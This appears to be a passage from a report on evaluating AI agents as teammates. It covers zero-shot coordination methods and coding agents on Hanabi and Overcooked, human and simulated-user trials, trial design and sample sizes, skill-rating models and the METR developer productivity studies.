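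Other-Play requires the researcher to know the symmetries in advance. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that these differ from kitchen to kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked. Even with the right symmetries, separate runs may reach equally good but incompatible solutions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) demonstrates this with a two-stage lever game and adds a rule for breaking the ties.

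Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no list of symmetries. It prepares an agent for strangers by letting it practise with many partners:

1. Researchers train several agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start.
2. They save copies of each agent at several points in its training. Early copies are clumsy and late ones are skilled.
3. They freeze all the copies and train a new agent to score well with every one of them.

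*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses one such population, with 24 members made by saving each of eight agents twice during training and once at the end.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 287 with their own copies but only 41 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play agents, which train with a population of partners, scored 159 and 166. They worked about equally well with copies and strangers, but scored much lower than self-play agents did with their own copies. A population may still lack the habits of a new partner. In another game, four agents had to go to four different destinations without agreeing who would go where. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own copies and 236 with agents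 from other runs.

Off-Belief Learning, which a team led by Hu published in 2021, controls how an agent interprets what its partner does:

1. Researchers choose a reference strategy, for example playing at random.
2. Whenever the agent sees an action, it estimates the hidden cards as if the partner had followed that reference. A random player's hint that a card is red reveals only that the card is red.
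3. A simulator deals hidden cards that fit this estimate and plays on from there, and the agent learns which actions work best.
4. The finished agent becomes the reference for the next level. A level-two agent can infer more from a hint, because a level-one partner gives hints for a purpose.

Each level builds on the one below, which leaves little room for different codes to develop in separate runs. In recent tests, level-four agents scored 24.1 in Hanabi self-play and 23.8 in cross-play. The method requires more computation and a simulator that can replay the game with different hidden cards. An equivalent simulator is seldom available for office work.

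### Coding agents overtake the specialised methods

These methods struggled on two newer benchmarks. In Overcooked V2, players see only part of the kitchen, and one player may know something about the order that the other does not. In Yokai, players use memory and a few hints to sort face-down cards by colour. Researchers expected progress to require new training algorithms, but *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) found that general-purpose coding agents now lead on both benchmarks.

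The coding agent receives a description of the game's rules and has up to two hours to write a program that will cooperate with independently written partners. It can test drafts only by having a program play with a copy of itself, and it has no access to the internet or to other runs. The finished program plays without further help from the language model. Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times with differently worded instructions, then paired the resulting programs, with 1,024 games per pairing.

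The table gives average scores in three of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, with self-play before the slash and cross-play after it. Scores can be negative because the game penalises wrong deliveries.

| Method | Demo Cook, simple | Grounded Coordination, simple | Test-time, simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |
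| GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

In the test-time kitchens, partners can succeed only by forming a convention while they play. No earlier method scored above 23 in cross-play in these kitchens. The programs succeeded by signalling a convention and trying another when they noticed the partner departing from it.

In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, the best earlier cross-play score was 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3. With imperfect memory, Other-Play scored zero and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in the same version, though over only 25 games.

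The models might have memorized solutions from their training data. When Chirra and colleagues questioned them, both Claude models could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any, and no model could reconstruct a layout exactly. The programs also cooperated well in two kitchens that the researchers had designed. Six runs of one model also have the advantage of similar reasoning, so their programs are hardly unfamiliar partners. However, programs from different models were also compatible, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. All these models were trained on much of the same human writing, which may also help them cooperate with people.

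Compatibility also depended on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise self-play, the more capable ones scored higher in self-play but had larger gaps between their self-play and cross-play scores. Stronger models are better at pursuing whichever goal they are given, even if it is the wrong goal for working with other partners.

### What a Hanabi score leaves out

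Success in cross-play between runs of one method is necessary for zero-shot coordination but not sufficient, as Chirra and colleagues emphasise. If a method's own runs cannot cooperate with each other, there is little reason to expect its agents to cooperate with anyone else. But ten runs may all learn the same convention, one that no person uses.

Their Hanabi results show how large the difference can be. They tested agents with bots that other researchers had trained on more than 147,000 games between people, and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the written conventions of a community of human players called the H-group. That bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. Every score in the table is out of 25, and a game counts as zero if the team loses all its lives.

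| Agent | Cross-play within the method | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a bonus for varied actions | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level four | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules and H-group conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid of GPT-6 Astra's program and self-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

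The agent with the best cross-play score was the worst partner for both kinds of human-like bot, so an evaluator who looked only at cross-play scores would have chosen that agent.

The H-group rows show that an agent can learn a group's conventions from a written description, without practising with anyone in the group. The same description did not help Claude Fable 5.1 when it was paired with the bots trained on human games. A convention helps when an agent's partners use it, so an insurer would need to give its claims agent the office's own conventions, such as what analysts mean when they mark a file "pending".

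To build the hybrid, researchers train a neural network by self-play and reward it for choosing the same actions as the coding agent's program. The hybrid combines the program's conventions with the network's ability to track a long game, and it scores higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself.

Evaluators often try to avoid the weakness of cross-play by testing with a held-out population, a varied set of partners the agent never met in training. Chirra and colleagues object that partners can be varied and new to the agent without resembling the ones it will meet once deployed. Bots trained on games between people come closer, but they imitate how people play with each other, and people may play differently with an agent that confuses them.

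### When the partner is a person

In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether an agent that did well with unfamiliar machines would also do well with people. They chose an agent trained with Other-Play that had achieved the highest recorded Hanabi score for two AI agents that had not played together before. For comparison, they used SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Twenty-nine people, most of whom considered themselves experts, played a series of games with each, without knowing which was which.

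Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but according to the laboratory's account, all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based partner. They found the learning agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well. One called the rule-based agent "dumb but workable" and said the learning agent knew the rules but did not play like part of a team. Another reported a headache from the stress. Moves that seemed illogical damaged trust the most, particularly when they brought no visible benefit soon afterwards. The self-described experts gave up on the learning agent more often, which worried Siu because experts are the likely users of such systems.

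In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents and rated them as teammates. Unlike in the earlier study, SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings. The results may differ because the new players came from a general university subject pool. Off-Belief agents were among the best rated, so people do not dislike learning agents as such.

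Siu and colleagues also checked which measurements from games between machines predicted people's ratings of the agents. They used the correlation r, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they excluded an agent that moved at random, r was 0.17 for self-play and 0.23 for cross-play between runs of the same method. For cross-play with other kinds of agents, r was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Even the score that people achieved with an agent predicted their rating of it only weakly (r = 0.20).

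These numbers partly reflect differences in how people rate the same agent, which no measurement of the agent could predict. With only seven agents left in the comparison, the study also cannot reliably show which measurement is best. But it does identify a specific kind of move that people object to. Participants could press a button whenever they found a partner's move questionable. Of the presses that followed a card the agent had played, 43% concerned a card that could be identified as unplayable from the information the agent already had. Evaluators can count such moves in games between artificial agents before testing an agent with people.

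Other recent trials had more encouraging results with artificial partners. TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, sorts recorded games between agents into types of strategy and trains an agent to respond to each type. During play, the agent predicts what a partner of each type would do next and gives more weight to the types whose predicted actions closely match what the partner does. It never drops a type completely, so it can adapt if the partner changes tactics.

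The researchers recruited 119 people online to play a harder version of Overcooked. Each played three four-minute rounds, one with TALENTS and one with each of two rival agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either rival (p = 0.003 for the overall difference). People also rated TALENTS higher than the simpler rival for trust and for how fluently the team worked. The researchers removed inactive players and careless survey answers, which, judging by their test statistics, left about 86 people in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. They also slowed the agents to human speed, so the study didn't test partners that act much faster than a person.

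Kang and colleagues trained partners to avoid certain positions in the kitchen, which forced them to develop different routes and habits, and then trained an agent with all of them. The agent had the highest cross-play score in each of the four kitchens reported in the main comparison. In a trial with 40 human players, it also scored highest in all five kitchens. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) limited the agent's view so that its partner was often out of sight. Their agent scored highest with 12 artificial partners it had not trained with, and then with 66 people, who also ranked it first most often.

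In these three trials, the agent that did best overall with artificial partners also did best with people. This is useful evidence, but each group of researchers was testing its own method, and researchers whose agents fail with people may be less likely to publish. The agents in each trial were also of broadly similar kinds. When Siu and colleagues compared agents that followed hand-written rules with agents trained by several kinds of learning, scores with artificial partners predicted people's ratings much less well.

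### Simulated users

To test an agent that handles customer requests or helps draft documents, developers usually have it talk with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human's part. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer service agents, the simulated user receives a goal, such as exchanging an order, and explains it to the agent over several messages. The agent looks up records and changes them according to the company's policy. A program then checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

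Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated this test in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* with 451 people in place of the simulated users. In three separate groups, the people worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent, then rated the conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared them with 31 language-model simulators.

They measured how closely each simulator matched people in communication style, in how it released information, in how it asked for clarification and in how it reacted to errors. For each feature, with M the simulator's value and H the human value, the match is:

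Match = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover kinds of behaviour, one covers how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people, and one covers how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. If people complained in 20% of conversations and a simulator in 5%, for example, the match for complaints would be 100 × 10/25, or 40.

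The human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all the details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people. The simulators also rated the agents too generously. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models specially trained to imitate users or people did no better than the best general ones.

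GPT-4o imitated people's writing poorly, scoring 31.5 for communication style against 87.4 for people. Yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by about 10 percentage points on average, not much more than the 8 points between human groups. An unconvincing simulator may therefore be good enough to estimate how often an agent completes simple requests, but useless for judging how people will experience the agent.

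In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether one simulator can represent different people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. They also ran all 115 retail tasks with different simulators. The agent was GPT-4o throughout, but it succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

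To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 31% of the American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Part of the first gap is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so a set of tasks with no successes will include some that are easier than they look. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap.

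The agent succeeded with 51% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among those aged 55 and over, it succeeded with 52% and 33%, though only 22 people in that age range spoke AAVE. The simulator's errors were also larger for AAVE speakers, averaging 20 percentage points compared with 12 for Standard American English speakers. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who tests only with the standard simulator would get a single success rate and would not learn that the agent serves some customers much worse than others.

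The models in both studies are older than those now in use, so newer simulators need their own comparison with people. Even a more realistic τ-bench customer would still just state a request and wait, while an analyst working on a claim knows things the agent does not, has opinions about the case and does part of the work. To test an agent for that role, the evaluator can vary how much the simulated analyst takes part, for example by having it say nothing, answer only when asked, volunteer corrections, or complete half the file. If the outcome is the same in all four conditions, either the simulated analyst had nothing useful to add or the agent is ignoring it, and the evaluator should be able to tell which from the conversation logs.

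### What artificial partners can screen for

The best screening tests look for a specific failure. An evaluator can replace the partner halfway through to test whether the agent notices the change. When this was done with a version of TALENTS that could not readily shift its weight to another type of partner, it scored lower in the second half. The evaluator can also hide the partner for part of the task to test whether the agent needs to watch it constantly. A test of a claims agent might use a simulated analyst who corrects the date of a loss in one message and, ten messages later, refers to it only as "the new date". If the agent goes back to the old date, developers can fix the fault before a real analyst encounters it.

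Evaluators should include difficult simulated users as well as polite ones, such as users who leave out a policy number, contradict themselves, write in a dialect or object when the agent is wrong. They should run the same tasks with several different models playing the user, and report the spread of the results along with the average. They should also compare a sample of the simulated conversations with real ones from the same kind of work.

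A low average score with other machines is a weak reason to reject an agent. In the 2025 Hanabi study, SmartBot averaged 10.4 points with other kinds of agent, while the Other-Play agent averaged 16.4. A cut-off at 12 would have eliminated SmartBot, the partner that all 29 people had preferred in 2021. SmartBot's rules, which were not learned from other machines, contained conventions that human players already knew.

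## Running a trial with people

Even if an agent does well with artificial partners, evaluators still have to test it with the people it is meant to help. The evaluator decides who takes part, which conditions each person works in, how much time and money participants get, and who grades the results. Any of these choices can make a useless agent look helpful or hide a real benefit.

### Participants and tasks

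Participants should resemble the agent's future users in skill, in experience with AI and in how much they care about the result. If an insurer tests its claims agent with students, it will learn how the agent helps beginners. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers brought their own tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add.

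People who bring their own tasks know what they need and notice when the agent gets it wrong. For this reason, *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a platform for testing human-agent collaboration, looked for people who currently needed to plan a trip, analyse data or survey research. But each person then does a different task, so an agent may look good because its users happened to bring easy ones.

Ready-made tasks make results easier to compare. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took its tasks from three public collections of professional assignments, in fields such as law, banking and medicine, and gave each participant tasks from their own occupation. Otherwise, a lawyer struggling with an unfamiliar spreadsheet could lower the agent's score.

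The agent should stay the same throughout the trial. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that students in the 2015 international PISA tests solved problems with scripted computer partners, so that everyone faced the same behaviour. An evaluator can't script the agent under test, because the trial measures how it responds to people, but can fix its version, instructions and tools. This is easy to get wrong. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that ran from May to July 2024, participants in the July workshop had a newer model than the others.

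### The same people or separate groups

If each person works both with and without the agent, their general ability affects both scores and largely cancels out in the difference, so the trial needs fewer participants. But people improve with practice or get tired, so the order of the sessions can affect the scores. In one comparison, *Collaborative Gym* had every participant first take turns with the agent and then use a version that did not require turns. If people did better in the second session, practice might be the reason.

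Varying the order solves this in the simplest case. Suppose the agent adds 10 points to an analyst's score, and practice adds 5 points to whichever session comes second. Analysts who get the agent second appear to gain 15 points from it, and those who get it first appear to gain 5. If half the analysts work in each order, the average gain is the correct 10 points. Each analyst also needs different claims in the two sessions, and the evaluator should swap the sets between analysts so that an easy set doesn't favour one condition.

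Testing the same people with and without the agent doesn't work if one session changes how they behave in the next. An analyst who sees the agent check a policy's start date may do the same afterwards without it. That raises the unaided score and makes the agent look less useful than it was. Using separate groups avoids the problem but requires more people.

Becker and colleagues instead randomised each task, using a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers had to describe each task before the flip, so that AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier trials had counted lines of code or completed changes, but these counts can rise just because AI writes wordier code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

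### Time, pay and cheating

An evaluator can fix the time and measure quality, or set a quality standard and measure time. If both vary, the evaluator can't tell whether a person who finished sooner with a worse result has gained anything. Becker and colleagues let developers take as long as they needed to get their code through the project's usual review, and compared the hours they spent. The Procter & Gamble participants all had a one-day workshop, and experts compared the quality of their proposals. A tight time limit can favour the agent, because people have less time to do the work themselves or find the agent's mistakes.

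Pay affects both effort and who takes part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests of AI, warns that incentives may change performance dramatically. Shao and colleagues paid $20 per completed task, with bonuses of $100, $50 and $50 for the three people with the highest skill ratings. A flat fee per task also rewards someone who submits the agent's first draft unread, and three prizes among 93 people may do little to prevent this. At Procter & Gamble, the best proposals went before business leaders. The researchers picked winners separately in each condition, so people without AI had the same chance of recognition as people with it.

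Participants may also break the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people in the group without AI may use a commercial chatbot after hours or get tips from someone in the other group. Even an ordinary search engine may now give them AI-written answers. Becker and colleagues had developers record their screens and found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. The Procter & Gamble researchers did not tell participants that other conditions existed.

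### How many people and tasks

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the trial has to detect. Let d be that difference in standard deviations, as with Hedges' g. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs approximately:

Separate groups: 16 / d² people in each group

Same people in both conditions: 16 (1 − r) / d² people in total

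Here r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions.

With a standard deviation of 20 points, agent B's gain over the unaided analysts gives a d of 0.8, which 25 analysts in each group are enough to detect. The insurer would need 256 analysts in each group to detect a 5-point difference between two agents, where d is 0.25. If the same analysts worked with both agents and their scores correlated at 0.6, about 102 analysts would be enough.

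The trial needs enough people and enough different cases. Ten analysts who each decide 20 claims provide less information than 200 analysts who decide one each, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If everyone decides the same 20 claims, adding analysts will not show whether the agent helps with other kinds of claim.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this whole approach. Based on practice runs with volunteers, it concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies, which should describe how AI changes people's behaviour. That is reasonable for a small study of how people use AI in the laboratory. But an insurer choosing between two agents needs to know how much better one is, which a detailed description of ten sessions won't show.

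### Grading open-ended work

A report or a product idea has no right answer to check it against, so whoever grades it should not know which condition it came from. At Procter & Gamble, experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how, and each proposal received more than three ratings on average. People working alone with AI wrote about 890 words, compared with 380 for those working alone without it, so the experts may have guessed from the length which proposals involved AI. However, longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI. AI users' initial ideas, before they developed one into a proposal, were also better on average, which suggests that polish doesn't fully explain their proposals' higher scores.

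Expert grading is slow, taking about an hour per comparison for GDPval, one of the task collections that Shao and colleagues used. They therefore used AI graders. The coding agent Gemini CLI read each task and wrote a marking scheme with 40 points for correctness, 25 for following the instructions, 20 for completeness and 15 for technical quality. Gemini CLI and another coding agent, Claude Code, then marked the work separately, and the score was the average of their marks.

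On 27 GDPval tasks, these marking schemes covered 82% of the official criteria. On 135 pieces of work, the automated scores correlated at 0.66 with scores based on the official criteria, or 0.72 without three outliers. The automated scores may be good enough to compare averages over many sessions, but they are too imprecise to judge one person's work.

### Separating the agent's contribution from the person's

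An agent that happens to work with more capable people will look better than it is. Random pairing evens this out in a large trial, but luck can still matter when each agent has only a few dozen sessions. Shao and colleagues deal with this by estimating the agent's skill and the person's skill together, using a method adapted from multiplayer video games.

They recruited 93 freelancers in the United States, who completed 386 sessions, each with one of five randomly assigned agents. Their model of the result is:

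Score = agent skill + human skill + noise

For each agent and person, the model holds an estimate of skill and a variance, V, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. When an agent and a person with independent estimates complete a session, the model updates both:

Surprise = observed score − (agent estimate + human estimate)

Change in agent estimate = surprise × V(agent) / [V(agent) + V(human) + V(noise)]

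Change in human estimate = surprise × V(human) / [V(agent) + V(human) + V(noise)]

Suppose the agent's estimate is 40 and the person's is 30, each with a variance of 100, and the noise has a variance of 50. The expected score is 70. If the team scores 85, the surprise is 15. Each partner's share is 100/250, or 0.4, so both estimates rise by 6, to 46 and 36. The remaining 3 points count as noise.

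Now suppose earlier sessions have already reduced the variance of the person's skill estimate to 25. The agent's skill is then less certain than the person's, so the agent gets most of the credit. Its estimate rises by 15 × 100/175, or about 8.6, and the person's rises by 15 × 25/175, or about 2.1.

One session is not enough to determine how much each teammate contributed, but a second session with a different agent helps. Continuing the first example, suppose the same person works with a new agent, whose estimate is 40 with a variance of 100, and the team scores 65 instead of the expected 76. The new agent's estimate falls to about 34.8 and the person's to about 32.9. The first agent's estimate rises from 46 to about 48.1, even though it took no part, because the person who helped it score 85 now looks weaker. When people work with several agents, evaluators can therefore compare those agents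 fairly.

Shao and colleagues ranked the agents by subtracting three standard deviations from each estimate, so that an agent could not reach the top through a few lucky sessions. They also ran three of the agents alone on the 165 tasks that participants had worked on. The two columns below use different scales, so only the order of the agents can be compared.

| Agent | Skill rating with people | Score alone |
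|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.2 | Not tested |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The three agents ranked in the reverse order when they worked with people from when they worked alone. Codex also beat Claude Code on all three public benchmarks that Shao and colleagues consulted. However, the solo scores were close, and three agents can finish in only six orders, so this reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

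The interface may matter too. Claude Cowork and Claude Code use the same language model, but Claude Code runs in a text terminal, while Cowork has a graphical interface for non-programmers. In 60% of sessions, Cowork's users told the agent how they wanted it to behave, compared with 39% to 49% for the other agents. A solo benchmark can't detect such an advantage because nobody uses the interface in one.

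Shao and colleagues calculate a probability of more than 99.9% that Cowork is better than Claude Code, which is far too confident. When they redrew the sessions at random 10,000 times, Cowork came first in only 71% of the draws. Their published averages and correlations imply that session scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With roughly 77 sessions per agent, the standard error of a simple average would be about 2.6 points, which is more than the gap between the two agents. The uncertainty in their model is about 0.15 points, and adjusting for people's skill is unlikely to explain so large a reduction.

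Another concern is that Gemini CLI and Claude Code both competed in the contest they marked. Language models tend to favour their own work, and Gemini CLI also wrote the marking schemes. This could have helped it win the solo test, where the work was entirely its own.

The model also assumes that an agent helps everyone equally. Suppose teams with one agent score 90 when the analyst is experienced and 50 when the analyst is new, while teams with another agent score 70 in both cases. In a trial with equal numbers of experienced and new analysts, the model would rate the two agents the same, although the insurer should give the first to experienced analysts and the second to new ones. A model that estimates each person's solo and collaborative abilities separately can represent more of these differences.

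People in the top quarter by estimated skill, working with an agent, beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27%. Part of this gap arises because people were sorted into quarters using results from the same sessions. Nobody worked without an agent, so the trial's results can be used to rank five agents from early 2026 but not to measure how much any of them helped.

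### Can AI stand in for a colleague?

The Procter & Gamble experiment did include people without AI. Its two-by-two design varied whether people worked alone or in pairs and whether they had AI. Such a design can show the effect of each factor and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

The 791 participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who worked together online. The AI was a chatbot based on GPT-4. If one member of a pair didn't turn up, the researchers moved the other to an individual condition.

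The table gives the average quality of the proposals, in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 (154 people) | 0.37 (155 people) |
| In pairs | 0.24 (115 pairs) | 0.39 (126 pairs) |

Individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. A colleague raised quality by 0.24 for people without AI but by only 0.02 for people who had it. Likewise, AI raised it by 0.37 for individuals but by only 0.15 for pairs. The difference between the two gains in either comparison, about −0.22, is called the interaction. A negative interaction suggests that AI and a colleague provide some of the same benefits, so a person who has one gains less from the other.

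From these figures, *The Cybernetic Teammate* estimates that about 60% of AI's benefit to individuals came from replacing what a colleague would contribute, and the other 40% from help that pairs could also use. The researchers call this split indicative, but even that may overstate the evidence. The published results imply a p-value of about 0.17 for the interaction, so it could be due to chance. The gain from giving AI to pairs was not statistically significant either (p = 0.24).

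A human colleague may still have helped people produce the best work. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI (p = 0.06) and 6% of individuals without it. Pairs without AI were also the best judges of their own ideas, picking the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for people with AI, alone or in pairs.

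AI also seemed to provide some of the encouragement people get from company. Compared with individuals working without AI, enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.46 standard deviations more for individuals with AI and by 0.27 more for pairs without it. But most of the pairs were strangers who worked together for a day, so the experiment does not show that AI can replace a long-time colleague. People with AI also received an extra hour of training in using it for this kind of work. And because the trial did not test the chatbot alone, it measured augmentation but not synergy. Many participants submitted proposals in which AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences, and a test of the AI alone would have helped to show what those people added.

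### Feeling faster and being faster

Asking people how much an agent helped is much cheaper than running a controlled trial, but the answers can be wrong. Becker and colleagues asked their developers before and after the trial, and compared the answers with the time spent on each task. They measured the effect of AI as:

S = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

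The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. The developers recorded the actual times themselves, and Becker and colleagues could compare these records with screen recordings. People can evidently keep a reasonable record of their hours and still misjudge how long the same work would have taken without AI.

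In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might make it feel faster, though the evidence for this explanation was unclear.

The forecasts also improved the measurement. A simple comparison of averages gave a slowdown of 34%, but the developers' forecasts from before the coin flip suggested that the tasks on which AI was allowed were slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. An evaluator can make the same adjustment with claims by having someone rate each claim's difficulty before assigning it to a condition.

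People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI produced better proposals on average, but were 9 percentage points less likely than individuals without it to expect their proposals to rank in the top tenth.

The developers in this trial were experts on large, old projects. They knew the code better than any AI did, and they used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown does not describe developers in general. Becker and colleagues expected that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might save a lot of time.

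### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, the research organisation that ran this trial, began a second one with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable and believes the true saving was probably larger.

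The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

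A trial will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks that AI helps most with. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true average saving is 26%. If the developer holds back 20 of the 40 tasks that AI helps most with, the trial will find a saving of 20%. If they hold back all 40, it will find 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the tasks held back are never assigned.

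Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mainly abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is. Other developers struggled to say how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent was busy. An evaluator should record the person's working time separately from the time between start and finish.

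METR suggests several alternatives. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from holding back the ones where AI helps most. Having each person work either with or without AI for the whole trial would reduce that problem too, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

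Time saved may also be the wrong measure when AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand. If they would never have built it by hand, the days "saved" exaggerate what the dashboard is worth. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Their answers are still their own estimates, and the first METR trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

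If an insurer's analysts won't work without their claims agent, the insurer can still compare it with another agent. That would show which agent is the better teammate, but not whether the analysts do better with either agent than alone. To find that out, an insurer should measure how well its analysts work before it introduces the first agent.

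## Measuring coordination while the work is under way

A team's score in a trial doesn't show how the partners reached it. Suppose two analysts each settle a claim correctly in ten minutes with the same agent. The first checks the policy while the agent searches for similar claims, then uses the results. The second waits six minutes for the search, ignores the results and rushes the decision. Both teams get full marks, though the second is more likely to fail on a harder claim. Evaluators can distinguish the two teams with process measures, which describe what the partners do during the task. They can compute most of these from a log of who did what and when.

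### Idle time, overlap and delay

Roboticists call a team fluent when the partners' actions are well coordinated in time. In 2019 Guy Hoffman introduced four measures of fluency: how long the person is idle, how long the robot is idle, how long both are active at once, and the delay between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next. That same year, Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel proposed two more, including the time when nobody is working. Researchers usually express these measures as shares of the total task time.

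Take an invented claim that occupies an analyst and an agent for ten minutes:

| Minutes | Analyst | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Waits | Extracts dates and amounts |
| 4 to 5 | Has not noticed that the agent is done | Waits |
| 5 to 8 | Finds the policy clause that applies | Waits |
| 8 to 10 | Writes the decision | Drafts the letter |

The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | What the evaluator adds up | Share of the ten minutes |
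|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | Minutes in which the analyst does nothing | 50% |
| Agent idle time | Minutes in which the agent does nothing | 40% |
| Concurrent activity | Minutes in which both work | 20% |
| Concurrent idleness | Minutes in which neither works | 10% |
| Functional delay | Gaps between one partner's finish and the other's start | 10% |

Functional delay can be negative. If the agent had started the letter a minute before the analyst settled on the clause, that handover would count as minus one minute. The sixth measure, resource delay, is the time between when a partner is ready to use something and when it becomes available. Here the analyst was ready at the start but waited four minutes for the dates and amounts.

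In office work, the evaluator has to decide what counts as idle. The log doesn't show when an analyst is thinking about a claim, and an analyst who is waiting for the agent on one claim may be working on another.

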